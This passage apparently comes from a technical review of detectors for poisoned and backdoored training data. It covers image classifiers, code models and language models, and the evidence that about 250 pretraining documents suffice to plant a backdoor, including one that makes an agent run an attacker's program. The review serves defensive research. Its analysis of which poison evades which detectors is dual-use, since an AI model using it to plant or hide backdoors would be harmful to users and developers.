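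Without step 2, SCR flags 47% to 63% of all clean images, depending on the dataset. The cut-off in step 4 is supposed to let through about 99% of clean images, but SCR fits the direction *u* to the suspect images, so they tend to score higher along it than the reference images do, even in a clean class. With step 2, SCR found no suspicious class in any of the three datasets without poison, and removed nothing.

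The false positive rate with screening averaged only 1.96% on CIFAR-10, but most of the false positives are probably in the target class. If all of them are, SCR deletes about a fifth of that class's clean images on average, and 58% in the TaCT test. On Tiny ImageNet, the false positive rate for TaCT was 0.56%, or about 560 clean images. Each class there has only 500 images, so at least one clean class must have failed the screening in some runs.

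The clean reference set also grows with the number of classes. At 30 images per class, it contains 300 images for CIFAR-10, 3,000 for CIFAR-100 and 6,000 for Tiny ImageNet, which has 100,000 training images.

### Where the eight older detectors failed

Yang and colleagues count a detector as failing on an attack if it catches less than 80% of the poison. Every older detector failed on at least one attack on each dataset. The table gives the average detection rate, followed by the number of failures:

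| Detector | CIFAR-10 (12 attacks) | CIFAR-100 (9 attacks) | Tiny ImageNet (9 attacks) |
|---|---|---|---|
| PSBD | 74%, 3 failures | 55%, 5 | 53%, 4 |
| SCAn | 40%, 7 | 66%, 3 | 66%, 3 |
| Beatrix | 81%, 4 | 37%, 7 | 54%, 5 |
| FLARE | 41%, 7 | 53%, 4 | 33%, 6 |
| AGPD | 71%, 4 | 43%, 5 | 64%, 3 |
| Confusion Training | 80%, 2 | 62%, 4 | 87%, 1 |
| SPECTRE | 86%, 2 | 66%, 3 | 66%, 6 |
| SAM-Beatrix | 83%, 5 | 69%, 5 | 78%, 4 |
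| SCR | 99.7%, 0 | 99.9%, 0 | 99.8%, 0 |

Of the detectors new here, PSBD disables random parts of a network and measures how its predictions shift. FLARE combines information from several layers, AGPD uses the gradients of a layer's activations, and SAM-Beatrix runs Beatrix on a model trained to respond more strongly to backdoors.

Some of these failures have more to do with the amount of poison than with the kind of trigger. A poisoning rate of 1% means 1,000 poisoned images in Tiny ImageNet, twice as many as the clean images in the target class. On CIFAR-100, a rate of 5% puts 2,500 poisoned images alongside 500 clean ones. When the clean images are the minority, a detector that looks for an unusual minority may flag them. This appears to have happened with SPECTRE, even though Yang and colleagues gave it the target class and the number of poisoned images. In the Blend test on Tiny ImageNet,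 it flagged 508 of the 1,000 poisoned images and, judging by its false positive rate, nearly all of the 500 clean ones.

SCR avoids this problem because it uses clean reference images to establish what is normal, however much poison the class contains. Yang and colleagues gave most of the other detectors the same clean images, but SPECTRE and FLARE use none.

### Retraining after removal

Yang and colleagues also removed the images that SCR flagged and trained a new network on the rest. They compared the result with removing exactly the poisoned images, and with removing the same number of images as SCR from each class at random. The table shows the average attack success rate afterwards:

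| Images removed | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Tiny ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same number per class, at random | 93.6% | 66.5% | 59.6% |
| Those flagged by SCR | 0.5% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Exactly the poisoned ones | 1.1% | 0.2% | 1.1% |

SCR did slightly better than perfect removal. Some triggered test images get the attacker's label through ordinary mistakes, as in the tests of spectral signatures. SCR also deletes many clean images of the target class, so the new network probably predicts that class less often. This would also explain why accuracy on the CIFAR-10 target class was 93.0% after SCR but 95.3% after perfect removal. Overall accuracy on clean images differed by at most 0.3 percentage points.

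### TellTale and the course of training

TellTale, which Gao and colleagues presented at the NDSS security conference in 2025, doesn't need a clean reference set. It records how well the model fits each sample throughout training, on the theory that the model learns the backdoor differently from its main task. There are five steps:

1. Train a model normally and record its loss (its error) on every sample after each pass over the data.
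2. Discard the passes before the model's accuracy levels off.
3. Compress the rest of each sample's loss curve into a shorter list of numbers, using a small network.
4. Apply a Fourier transform, which describes a sequence as a sum of waves, and keep the strength and phase of each wave.
5. Group the results with DBSCAN, and treat samples outside the main group as poison.

Unlike k-means, DBSCAN doesn't have to split a clean dataset. When Gao and colleagues used k-means instead, it flagged 51% of the images in clean data.

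Gao and colleagues report that removing step 4 lowered the detection rate to 83.3% and raised the false positive rate to 40.1%. It's less clear why the transform helps. It operates on the list after compression has shortened it, and the shortened list may no longer follow the order of training. The transform also changes the distances between samples, so the results without it may be poor partly because DBSCAN's fixed neighbourhood distance no longer suited the data. Gao and colleagues don't mention adjusting that distance.

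On CIFAR-10, TellTale caught 99.9% of the poison for BadNets, 99.8% for Blend, 97.3% for WaNet and 97.2% for ISSBA, with false positive rates of at most 0.23%. The poisoning rate was 5% for WaNet and 1% for the others. Here is how it compared with ASSET and Confusion Training on harder tests, with the detection rate followed by the false positive rate:

| CIFAR-10 test | Poisoning rate | ASSET | Confusion Training | TellTale |
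|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narcissus | 0.05% | 90.7% / 1.5% | 12.0% / 8.3% | 95.5% / 0.6% |
| Trigger that works on one source class | 2% | 73.4% / 37.5% | 96.8% / 2.4% | 97.6% / 0.5% |
| Adap-Blend | 0.3% | 65.3% / 24.6% | 93.5% / 4.9% | 95.3% / 2.0% |
| No poison | 0% | – / 37.0% | – / 6.6% | – / 1.2% |

TellTale's main advantage is its low false positive rates. If 1% of a dataset were poisoned, about 86% of the images TellTale flagged would be poisoned at its BadNets rates, compared with about 34% for SCR and less than 10% for RPP at their average rates on CIFAR-10. Narcissus, however, poisons only 25 images, so even with a false positive rate of 0.6%, about 13 in 14 flagged images are clean.

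According to the paper's abstract, TellTale detected at least 95.52% of the poison in all evaluations, with at most 0.61% false positives. Several results in the paper fall outside those limits. In the Adap-Blend test, the detection rate was lower and the false positive rate was higher. The false positive rate was also 1.24% on clean data and 0.75% on a 1,000-class ImageNet test, and the detection rate was 94.65% on recordings of spoken digits. These differences are small, and the results are still very good.

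TellTale can also screen data for models that predict numbers instead of classes. In one test, the model estimated people's ages from photographs, and the poisoned photographs contained a white square and were labeled with an age of 50. TellTale caught all of the poisoned photographs with 0.04% false positives, which is encouraging, but there were only about 41 of them.

### Why the same detector gets different scores

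The three papers disagree completely about how well Confusion Training finds Adap-Blend poison on CIFAR-10:

| | RPP tests | TellTale tests | SCR tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection rate | 86.7% | 93.5% | 0% |
| False positive rate | 6.5% | 4.9% | 5.6% |
| Poisoning rate | Not stated | 0.3% | 1% |
| Cover samples | Not stated | 0.3% | 1% |
| Attack success rate without a defence | Above 90% | 73.8% | Above 80% |
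| Network | PreActResNet-18 | ResNet-18 | ResNet-18 |
| Clean images for Confusion Training | Recommended settings | Number not stated | 300 |

The networks are closely related, so they are unlikely to explain much of the gap. The amount of poison doesn't explain it either. More poison usually makes detection easier, but the SCR tests used over three times as much as the TellTale tests. Both sets of tests used as many cover samples as poisoned ones.

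The size of the clean set is a more plausible cause. Confusion Training had 300 clean images on CIFAR-10. It did far better against Adap-Blend on CIFAR-100, where it had 3,000, and caught 85% of the poison on Tiny ImageNet, where it had 6,000. But other attacks don't follow this pattern. Confusion Training caught 96.8% of the WaNet poison on CIFAR-10 with 300 clean images, and none on CIFAR-100 with 3,000. Settling the question would require repeating the Adap-Blend test and changing only the number of clean images.

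The 0% is also too low to be due to chance. Flagging 5.6% of the images at random would catch about 28 of the 500 poisoned ones, but Confusion Training caught none on average over ten runs. It was probably flagging images from the wrong classes every time. Yang and colleagues may also have run it incorrectly, but there is no evidence of this in the published results.

Activation clustering shows a similar gap between studies, catching 88% of the Adap-Blend poison in the RPP tests and 0% in Qi and colleagues' original experiment. The difference here may come from the amount of poison. Lin and colleagues required a higher attack success rate than Qi and colleagues had reached, which probably took more poison and made detection easier.

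Many of the results also agree. On the other five attacks that both teams used, Confusion Training's detection rates in the RPP and SCR tests differ by at most eight percentage points, but its false positive rates were two to six times as high in the RPP tests. Lin and colleagues also agree with Gao and colleagues about Narcissus. In their tests, Confusion Training caught 22% of the poison and ASSET caught 92%, compared with 12% and 91% in the TellTale tests.

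### Who tests the detectors

The teams that developed RPP, SCR and TellTale ran the comparisons themselves, so they had more reason to tune their own detectors than the others. Lin and colleagues ran the older methods with their inventors' recommended settings and did not adjust them for classes of unequal size. This is a fair way to compare many methods, but a defender who knew the data was unbalanced might get better results by adjusting them.

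Agreement between rival teams, such as the similar scores for ASSET on Narcissus, is therefore useful evidence.

A committee at NDSS ran TellTale's published code and confirmed that it reproduces the result for a trigger that works on one source class. The code comes with data that Gao and colleagues had already processed, so users can repeat the analysis without training a model. The check supports the later steps of the method on one attack, but doesn't test whether new training runs would give the same result.

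Abad, Krček and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, reviewed how 183 papers published between 2018 and 2025 tested backdoor defences. Over 73% of the defences were tested on MNIST or CIFAR-10, while only about 20% of papers used the full ImageNet benchmark. Few papers considered clean-label attacks, and hardly any tested defences against an attacker who knew about them. About 80% of the papers came with source code, which allows others to repeat the tests.

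The three detector papers do better than this. All include clean-label attacks and datasets harder than CIFAR-10, and Lin and colleagues try two attacks designed to evade RPP. They also report running times, which Abad and colleagues say researchers almost never do. On one A100 processor, RPP took about ten minutes to train its preliminary model on CIFAR-10 and 0.016 seconds to check each image, or about 13 minutes for the whole training set.

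Abad and colleagues also ran more than 3,000 experiments with 16 defences, five attacks and four types of network. They report that performance varied substantially with the setup, and that some defences did much worse on harder datasets and stealthier attacks than their inventors had claimed. This is independent evidence that published scores tend to be optimistic. The evidence applies less directly to poisoned-sample detectors, because nearly 60% of the defences in the review work on a finished model and fewer than 5% work purely before training.

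## Screening code and text used to train language models

The image detectors compared in the last section all relied on class labels, a preliminary model trained on the suspect data, or both. Often, neither is available for the text used to train language models. Developers train these models in two main stages, pretraining on an enormous collection of web pages, books and code, then fine-tuning on a much smaller set. The smaller set is often instruction data, in which each sample pairs a request with a response. Most tests of text detectors use fine-tuning data.

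### What changes without classes

An image detector can compare a picture labelled "bird" with the other birds. Written answers rarely repeat, so they don't form classes, and the defender has to compare each sample with the whole dataset. This makes poison harder to find. Poison that makes up 10% of one CIFAR-10 class is only about 1% of the whole dataset, so the distance required by the guarantee for spectral signatures rises from 7.7*σ* to 24.5*σ*. *σ* is also larger, because a whole dataset varies more than one class.

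Triggers can also be ordinary language. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Stealthy Backdoor Samples based on Intra-class Distance for Large Language Models*, give the example of a model that produces politically biased text whenever a request contains both "Joe Biden" and "discussing". Many clean samples contain those words, so they stand out less than a meaningless string of letters. The detection rate for one kind of trigger therefore can't reliably predict the rate for the other.

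The third difference is the size of the dataset. Before fine-tuning, a defender can usually do a trial run on the suspect data. A trial run of pretraining would take about as much compute as the real one, so the defender has to filter the data before training on it. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) reports that the number of poisoned samples matters more than their share, so poison may also be extremely rare in a large corpus.

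### Spectral signatures on code models

Le, Le-Cong and colleagues (2025), in *Signature in Code Backdoor Detection, how far are we?*, tested spectral signatures on models that summarise Python functions. The poisoned functions all had the same false summary, which said that the function loads safely from disk. There were three kinds of trigger:

- a fixed trigger, which is the same piece of inactive code every time
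- a grammatical trigger, which is inactive code that varies at random
- an adaptive trigger, which consists of variable names chosen to suit each function.

Without a defence, every attack succeeded 100% of the time, even with 1% of the data poisoned.

Earlier work on code had kept the 2018 rule of removing 1.5 times the assumed number of poisoned samples. It had already increased the number of directions used for scoring from one to ten. Le and colleagues compared these usual settings with 28 others. They varied the number of directions from 1 to 50, took representations from either CodeBERT or CodeT5 (two code models that are small by current standards), and removed either 10% or 15% of the dataset. The table gives the attack success rate after removal and retraining:

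| Trigger | Poisoning rate | ASR, usual settings | ASR, best settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 1% | 0% | 0% |
| Fixed | 5% | 98.3% | 28.1% |
| Fixed | 10% | 100% | 42.1% |
| Grammatical | 1% | 0% | 0% |
| Grammatical | 5% | 100% | 4.3% |
| Grammatical | 10% | 100% | 99.0% |
| Adaptive | 1% | 0% | 0% |
| Adaptive | 5% | 0% | 0% |
| Adaptive | 10% | 39.0% | 13.7% |

Le and colleagues report that better settings lowered the attack success rate (ASR) by an average of 41.67 percentage points across six attacks for which the usual settings weren't the best. In their table, the ASR falls in only five of the nine attacks, and the average drop over all nine is about 28 points, which is still a large improvement. But the last column shows the best setting for each attack, which the researchers could identify only because they had the triggers. They also ran the detector on the test inputs and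 counted an attack as successful only if the input got past it, so these rates may be lower than if the detector had screened only the training data.

No setting worked well everywhere. With 1% of the data poisoned, using fewer than ten directions mostly left the ASR at 100%, while using 15 or more mostly brought it down to zero. With more poison, fewer directions worked better. At 10%, two directions worked best, but the average ASR was still above 70%. This is probably because rare poison adds little to the spread of the data, so the direction that reveals it may be only the tenth or twentieth widest. Common poison probably dominates the first few directions, and including more only blurs the scores. Results also depended on the model used to produce the representations. Against the fixed trigger at 10%, CodeBERT representations brought the ASR down to 42%, but those from CodeT5 left it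 at 100%.

The comparison uses attack success, but detection rates can be calculated from the share of clean samples among those the detector kept, which the paper also reports. With 5% of the data poisoned and 15% removed, this share was 99.83% for the fixed trigger, 99.69% for the grammatical one and 99.67% for the adaptive one. The detection rates were therefore about 97%, 95% and 94%, each with a false positive rate of about 11%. The fixed trigger had the highest detection rate but also the highest remaining ASR, at 28%. The adaptive attack failed completely, although the detector missed about twice as much of its poison as it did of the fixed trigger's.

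Le and colleagues recommend using this share to choose settings, because it tracked the ASR more closely than the detection rate did (rank correlations of 0.76 and 0.31). A defender can't calculate the share or the detection rate without knowing which samples are poisoned. The size of the advantage is also puzzling, because once the poisoning rate and the amount removed are fixed, each measure determines the other, so they should rank the settings identically. Among the tests with 5% poison, where only the amount removed could make the rankings differ, the correlations were still 0.57 and −0.05.

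The defender has to know roughly how much of the data is poisoned to choose the number of directions. Le and colleagues suggest looking at BLEU, which scores how closely the model's summaries match the reference summaries. When the test data contained the grammatical trigger at the same rate as the training data, BLEU rose from 17.5 for a clean model to 18.0 at 1% poison, 21.5 at 5% and 25.6 at 10%, because the model had memorized the false summary. A developer whose score is far above the published one might therefore suspect heavy poisoning, but this only works if the attacker also poisoned the test data.

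### Perplexity and odd words

Many text filters look for writing that a language model finds hard to predict. If the model gives the *i*th of *n* words a probability *p*ᵢ, the text's perplexity is

exp(−(1/*n*) Σ ln *p*ᵢ).

If a model gives each word in a nine-word sentence a probability of 1 in 20, the sentence's perplexity is 20. Adding a meaningless string with a probability of one in a million raises it to 59, if the other probabilities stay the same. Adding the same string to a 300-word article only raises the perplexity from 20 to 20.7, so a short trigger barely changes the perplexity of a long text.

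ONION, a detector from 2021, removes one word at a time and checks whether the perplexity falls. In tests by Chen, Zhang and colleagues with rare strings such as "GF" as triggers, it caught all the poisoned samples in each of three datasets, but it also flagged 59% to 85% of the clean ones. They had set the threshold to zero, so ONION could flag a sample for any word whose removal made the sentence even slightly more predictable.

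Single samples are noisy in code as well. *Show Me Your Code! Kill Code Poisoning* (2025) found no perplexity threshold that separated poisoned snippets from clean ones, because a harmless name can be just as surprising as a trigger. Its method adds up the change in perplexity that each token (a name or symbol) causes across all the snippets. A trigger that appears in hundreds of snippets gets a much higher total than a harmless name that looks odd in one. This should work less well for adaptive triggers, which use different names in each function.

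Perplexity filters catch almost no fluent poison. In *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks*, Wu, Hong and colleagues (2026) poisoned data that developers might use to improve their models' scores on standard tests. One trigger was a fixed change to the labels of multiple-choice options, and the others were topics that occurred naturally in the text. With the false positive rate limited to 5%, a perplexity filter caught 2.8% of the poison with the label trigger and none of the poison with topic triggers, whereas flagging 5% of the samples at random would have caught about 5% of each.

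The poison in *Thought-Transfer* (2026) was written-out reasoning on scientific problems. A perplexity threshold that caught 15% of the poisoned samples also removed 18% of the clean ones. The test used only 100 samples of each, so the difference could easily be chance, but there is no sign that perplexity separated poisoned samples from clean ones.

Fluent poisoned text can be easier to predict than clean text. The biased responses in *Cascading Adversarial Bias from Injection to Distillation in Language Models* (2025) had an average perplexity of 7.8, compared with 14.1 for ordinary responses in the same training set, so a filter that removes hard-to-predict text would have removed mostly clean samples.

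More elaborate searches for unusual text haven't done much better. *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (2026) tested three anomaly detectors on poison that resembled normal instruction data, running each on the requests alone, the responses alone and the two together. Most of these combinations found no poison. The best had an F1 of 0.378 and missed more than half of the poison.

### Grouping samples by their responses

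A defender can also ignore the trigger and look at what the poison teaches the model to write. In many backdoor attacks, every poisoned response contains the same sentence. Chen, Zhang and colleagues use this in a detector called RFTC, which has four steps:

1. Give each request to a small reference model from another source.
2. Split the training response into sentences, and mark the sample as suspicious if any sentence has very few word pairs in common with the reference model's answer.
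3. Describe each suspicious response by its word frequencies, giving more weight to words that few responses contain, and group the responses with k-means.
4. Treat the group whose members differ most from each other as clean, and all the other groups as poison.

Step 4 works because clean responses are about many different things, while poisoned ones repeat the attacker's sentence.

They compared RFTC with two other detectors. One rewords each request and flags the sample if the trained model's output changes a lot. The other, GraCeFul, calculates how each sample would change a model's output layer, groups the results, and flags the smaller group. The table shows results on Chinese–English translation and on questions about short passages, with the detection rate followed by the false positive rate, both in percent. The poisoning rates ranged from 1% to 5%:

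| Trigger | Task | Rewording | GraCeFul | RFTC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rare string | Translation | 40.0 / 53.7 | 49.3 / 2.3 | 98.0 / 0 |
| Rare string | Questions | 61.5 / 74.2 | 100 / 20.0 | 96.1 / 0 |
| Pair of interjections | Translation | 62.8 / 48.9 | 34.0 / 4.0 | 98.1 / 0 |
| Pair of interjections | Questions | 91.2 / 38.9 | 66.7 / 21.1 | 95.9 / 0 |
| Sentence structure | Translation | 13.0 / 37.9 | 97.6 / 3.8 | 97.6 / 0 |
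| Sentence structure | Questions | 85.0 / 49.5 | 100 / 16.9 | 98.2 / 0 |

RFTC did about equally well against triggers based on rare strings, ordinary words and grammar, as expected for a method that doesn't look for the trigger. But its success depends on the attacker using a fixed output. Poisoned responses that express the same bias in different words would share less vocabulary and might end up in the clean group.

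The false positive rate of zero also doesn't hold on clean data, where RFTC flagged 4.7% of the translation set and 9.4% of the question set. Chen, Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that step 2 needs tasks with a fairly definite right answer. Two good translations of a sentence share many word pairs, but two good answers to an open question may share hardly any.

The RFTC paper says the method is unaffected when poison is rarer, but one of the paper's results contradicts this. When 1% of a 10,000-sample translation set was poisoned with rare strings, RFTC caught only 65.4% of the poisoned samples. The attack used several different malicious sentences, so RFTC may have put all the samples containing one of them in the clean group.

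Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *GradSentry*, avoid grouping altogether. Like GraCeFul, GradSentry calculates each sample's gradient, or how it would change the model's output layer. It then finds the gradient's 16 largest singular values, which measure how strongly the change acts in different directions. Dividing each value by their sum gives shares *q*₁ to *q*₁₆, and the sample's score is their entropy, scaled to lie between 0 and 1:

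*H* = −(Σ *q*ⱼ ln *q*ⱼ) / ln 16.

For example, with four values, the same calculation divides by ln 4. If one direction dominates, with shares of 0.8, 0.1, 0.05 and 0.05, the score is 0.51. If the shares are 0.3, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.2, the score is 0.99. Zhao and colleagues found that poisoned samples tend to have higher scores. Their explanation is that the model has to learn both the normal task and the link between trigger and output from a poisoned sample, which spreads the change over more directions. GradSentry sets its threshold in the gap between the low and high scores, or at 0.7 by default if there is no clear gap.

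The main tests used Llama-2-7B, four sets of questions, and a poisoning rate of 10%. GradSentry caught all the poison in all 16 tests, including those in which the trigger was a biblical writing style instead of inserted words. Zhao and colleagues report F1 instead of false positive rates, so the false positive rates given here are calculated from F1 and the poisoning rate. On the WebQA questions, GradSentry's false positive rate was between 8% and 10%. CUBE, a method that groups representations, also caught all the poison but flagged 20% to 23% of the clean samples. GraCeFul caught 89% to 90% of the poison with almost no false positives. None of the three methods did noticeably worse on the biblical style than on the inserted words.

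This is good evidence that a natural-sounding trigger doesn't by itself hide poison from gradient methods. But every poisoned response in these tests ended with the same invitation to click a link. An unexpected link at the end of a factual answer probably affects the gradient strongly whatever the trigger is, so the results don't show how GradSentry would handle responses that are merely biased.

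### Language models as judges

A language model can read each sample and judge whether it looks poisoned. Unlike a perplexity filter, it can take meaning into account, so it should recognise an out-of-place link or a harmful instruction. Poisoned samples are harder for it to detect when each one is reasonable on its own. In *Thought-Transfer*, a language-model judge failed to separate poisoned reasoning from clean.

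In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) confirmed that language-model judges and word-frequency filters stop standard attacks. But some model-written poison survived all 11 data-level defences they tested, including spectral signatures and activation clustering.

Judges can also miss plain errors. In *Anti-AI in the Wild*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) collected output from Poison Fountain, a service that sends faulty text and code to the programs that gather web pages for AI training. Three people checked 322 of these documents for false facts, broken logic and misused programming functions, and found at least one such defect in 68%. They agreed closely, with a kappa of 0.92 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance). Six language models given the same instructions agreed with the human verdicts much less, with kappas between 0.16 and 0.57.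 A judge that can't reliably find errors isn't a dependable filter for this kind of poison, although kappa doesn't measure the share of poison caught, and some defective documents are just honest mistakes.

### What researchers have tested at pretraining scale

Developers already filter pretraining data, mainly to remove junk and duplicates. Zhang and colleagues rebuilt four public filtering pipelines and ran samples of up to about 2,000 documents through them. The code pipeline, StarCoder2, kept 93.6% of the Poison Fountain code and 95.0% of ordinary code from GitHub. As a poison detector, it would have a detection rate of 6.4% and a false positive rate of 5.0%. The share of code with defects was about two thirds before and after filtering.

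The pipelines for text removed far more, but for reasons unrelated to poison. The table shows the share of documents that each one removed:

| Documents | FineWeb | C4 | DCLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poison Fountain text | 87.0% | 49.2% | 99.9% |
| Unfiltered web pages | 91.3% | 84.7% | 99.8% |
| Real technical documentation | 99.7% | 44.7% | 99.8% |
| Pages already in the FineWeb dataset | 15.2% | 20.4% | 98.8% |

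DCLM's 99.9% removal rate means very little, because DCLM removed nearly everything else too. Most of the Poison Fountain text reads like software documentation, and Zhang and colleagues traced most of DCLM's removals to one rule, which requires most words to contain a letter. That rule removed real documentation even more often. When the researchers applied DCLM's quality classifier separately, it accepted 42.6% of the Poison Fountain text but only 11.2% of real English web pages.

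The pipelines were no better at detecting three published attacks known to work on models. Zhang and colleagues compared each set of poisoned samples with the same samples before poisoning, and the shares that passed the pipelines differed by at most 6.4 percentage points. In film reviews with a rare-word trigger, an added perplexity filter removed slightly more of the poisoned versions, but none of the three text pipelines includes such a filter.

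Quality filters can stop crude poison. *Winter Soldier* (2025) tested pretraining poison that wasn't designed to look natural, and a standard quality classifier rated all of it as low quality. The test doesn't show how many clean documents the classifier would also reject.

Near-duplicate matching also helps little against Poison Fountain, which generates a new document for every request. Common Crawl, the public web archive that supplies much pretraining data, captured Poison Fountain's output 14 times in the first half of 2026, and all 14 documents were different.

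Zhang and colleagues ran the only full-scale search in these studies, looking for 36 known captured pages from Nepenthes, a program that traps web crawlers in endless pages of generated nonsense. They searched the corresponding parts of FineWeb, more than 443 million documents, and found one of the 36. Their rebuilt pipeline had kept 3% of such pages, so about one would be expected to remain. This suggests that small tests of a pipeline can predict results in the real corpus, though a single page is weak evidence. They didn't test the private filters that AI companies use, or train a model to see whether the faulty documents do harm.

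The studies of gradient and clustering methods described here used only fine-tuning data. Some of these methods would be hard to scale up. Chen, Zhang and colleagues couldn't run the clustering step on their full translation dataset, even with 256 GB of memory, but could run it after screening the data with the reference model. GradSentry scores each sample separately, taking 20 to 50 milliseconds with a 7-billion-parameter model. At that rate, 443 million documents would take one processor between 103 and 256 days, or a few hundred processors about a day. Web pages are usually longer than the questions in the tests, so they would take more computing time, but probably not a prohibitive amount.

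False positives could be a bigger problem. If 1,000 of the 443 million documents were poisoned, GradSentry, with a false positive rate of 9%, would flag about 40 million clean documents, or roughly 40,000 for every poisoned one. Developers already discard most of what they collect, so they might accept that loss. But they would be relying on a detection rate measured with at least 1% of the samples poisoned, compared with about 0.0002% in this example.

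## How much poison remains when detectors are combined

Every detector described so far misses some kind of poison, so a defender might run several and remove any sample that any of them flags. How much this helps depends on whether the detectors miss the same samples. Researchers usually report each detector's detection rates separately, so we don't know how many samples they all miss.

### How miss rates combine

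Let *m*₁ and *m*₂ be the shares of poisoned samples that two detectors miss. Together they miss a share *M*, the samples that get past both. If their errors are independent, then

*M* = *m*₁*m*₂.

If the errors aren't independent, *M* can still be no larger than the smaller of the two miss rates. It also has a lower limit. The share of samples that at least one detector misses is *m*₁ + *m*₂ − *M*, which can't exceed 1. Therefore

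max(0, *m*₁ + *m*₂ − 1) ≤ *M* ≤ min(*m*₁, *m*₂).

False positives accumulate when detectors are combined. If two detectors flag shares *f*₁ and *f*₂ of the clean samples, together they flag *f*₁ + *f*₂ − *f*₁*f*₂ when their errors are independent. Otherwise, the total can be anywhere from the larger of the two rates to their sum, capped at 100%.

Suppose two detectors each catch 90% of the poison and flag 5% of the clean images, in a set of 50,000 images of which 500 are poisoned:

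| Overlap between the two detectors' errors | Poisoned images left | Clean images flagged |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 4,950 |
| As much as chance would produce | 5 | about 4,826 |
| Complete | 50 | 2,475 |

A fairly weak correlation is enough to spoil the result. If *ρ* is the correlation between the two detectors' misses, then

*M* = *m*₁*m*₂ + *ρ*√(*m*₁(1 − *m*₁)*m*₂(1 − *m*₂)).

With *ρ* = 0.2, the pair would leave 14 poisoned images instead of 5. Some correlation is likely when both detectors use representations from the same trained model, because neither can find a difference that the model doesn't encode.

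A defender who needs fewer false positives could remove only the images that both detectors flag. If the detectors' errors are independent, this would remove only about 124 clean images, but it would leave 95 poisoned ones.

### Three detectors with the same blind spot

Yang and colleagues, who proposed SCR, ran nine detectors on the same poisoned datasets, so their results can show how a combination might behave. Take three of the older detectors, PSBD, FLARE and AGPD. On CIFAR-10 they caught an average of 74.07%, 41.25% and 71.19% of the poison. If their errors were independent, together they would miss

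0.2593 × 0.5875 × 0.2881 ≈ 4.4%,

and catch about 95.6%.

On BAAT, a clean-label attack that changes an attribute of the pictured object, PSBD caught 0.20% of the poison and the other two detectors caught none, so the combination catches one of the 500 poisoned images. It also flags at least 26% of the clean images, the share PSBD flags alone, and possibly as many as 50%. Deleting 26% of the dataset at random would have removed about 130 of the poisoned images.

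The same attacks tend to be hard for all three detectors, so multiplying the detectors' average miss rates underestimates how much poison remains. Multiplying the miss rates for each attack and then averaging the results gives a better estimate. This raises the expected share of missed poison from 4.4% to 15.5%, nearly all of it from BAAT and COMBAT, another clean-label attack. The average for the other ten attacks is only about 0.04%.

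Even the 15.5% figure underestimates how much poison remains when attackers can choose their method, because it assumes that all twelve attacks are equally likely. An attacker who tried them against these detectors would pick BAAT and get 499 of 500 poisoned images through. A hash check as a first layer has a similar weakness, because an attacker who expects it can poison the data before it is published.

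### Detectors that cover for each other

Confusion Training caught all the BAAT poison and flagged 4.89% of the clean images, so adding it to the three original detectors would leave no BAAT poison undetected. In that test, the original three would add almost nothing except false positives. But a defender who doesn't know the attack can't rely on Confusion Training alone, because it caught none of the poison from BPP or Adap-Blend, while AGPD caught 97% of the poison from each.

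Confusion Training and AGPD therefore make a good pair on CIFAR-10. The next table compares the joint miss rate predicted from their averages with the highest rate that their results on each attack allow:

| Dataset | Confusion Training misses | AGPD misses | Joint misses if independent | Joint misses at most | Attack that may leave the largest share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 20% | 29% | 5.7% | 2.3% | COMBAT, up to 9% |
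| CIFAR-100 | 38% | 57% | 21.6% | 16.4% | FTrojan, 100% |
| Tiny ImageNet | 13% | 36% | 4.7% | 0.8% | BAAT, up to 3% |

Even in the worst case, the pair misses less poison than it would if the two detectors' misses were independent, since each catches much of what the other misses. But good results on CIFAR-10 did not carry over to CIFAR-100. Both detectors caught at least 98.8% of the FTrojan poison on CIFAR-10, and neither caught any of the 2,500 poisoned images on CIFAR-100. On Tiny ImageNet, the pair flagged at least 16% of the clean images on average, mostly because of AGPD.

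The rates used in these calculations are also uncertain. Two other teams found that Confusion Training caught most of the Adap-Blend poison, which would make AGPD less necessary.

### How many poisoned documents are enough

Whether the remaining poison matters depends on how many samples the attack needs. On CIFAR-10, 25 Narcissus images were enough to plant a backdoor, while 57 images left over from one of Tran and colleagues' attacks were not. The most systematic evidence for language models is *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, for which Souly, Rando and colleagues trained 72 models from scratch.

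The models had 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion parameters. Each was trained on about 20 tokens (words or pieces of words) per parameter, a common rule for using computing power efficiently. The researchers also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double that amount. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the data at random and repeated each combination with three random seeds. The backdoor made the model write gibberish after a trigger phrase. The researchers compared the perplexity of the model's output with and without the trigger on 300 prompts, and counted the attack as successful if the trigger raised perplexity by more than 50.

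Every model trained with 250 or 500 poisoned documents had a working backdoor, with perplexity rising by more than 200, but no model trained with 100 did. The 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training tokens for the 13-billion-parameter model and 0.0035% for the smallest model on its standard amount of data. The backdoor worked in the larger model even though it was trained on over 20 times as much clean text. The paper suggests that larger models make up for this dilution because they can learn from fewer examples.

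The researchers found the same pattern in smaller experiments. When they continued training an existing 6.9-billion-parameter model on data that was between 0.1% and 5% poisoned, the attack's success depended mostly on how many poisoned samples the model had seen. The same was true when they fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to obey harmful requests containing a trigger, even as they increased the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 samples.

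The threshold for this backdoor could be anywhere between 100 and 250, because the pretraining experiments tested only three amounts of poison. The backdoor makes the model write gibberish, which is a simple behaviour, and the researchers leave open whether complex ones need more poison. They also didn't give the pretrained models the further training that turns a raw model into an assistant. In a separate test, continued training on clean data slowly weakened a backdoor that switched the model's language from English to German.

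### A follow-up with agents

*Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) addresses two of these gaps. Hu, Hu and colleagues trained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens of web text, then used only clean data to turn each model into an agent that carries out tasks by running computer commands. The backdoor made the agent download and run an attacker's program.

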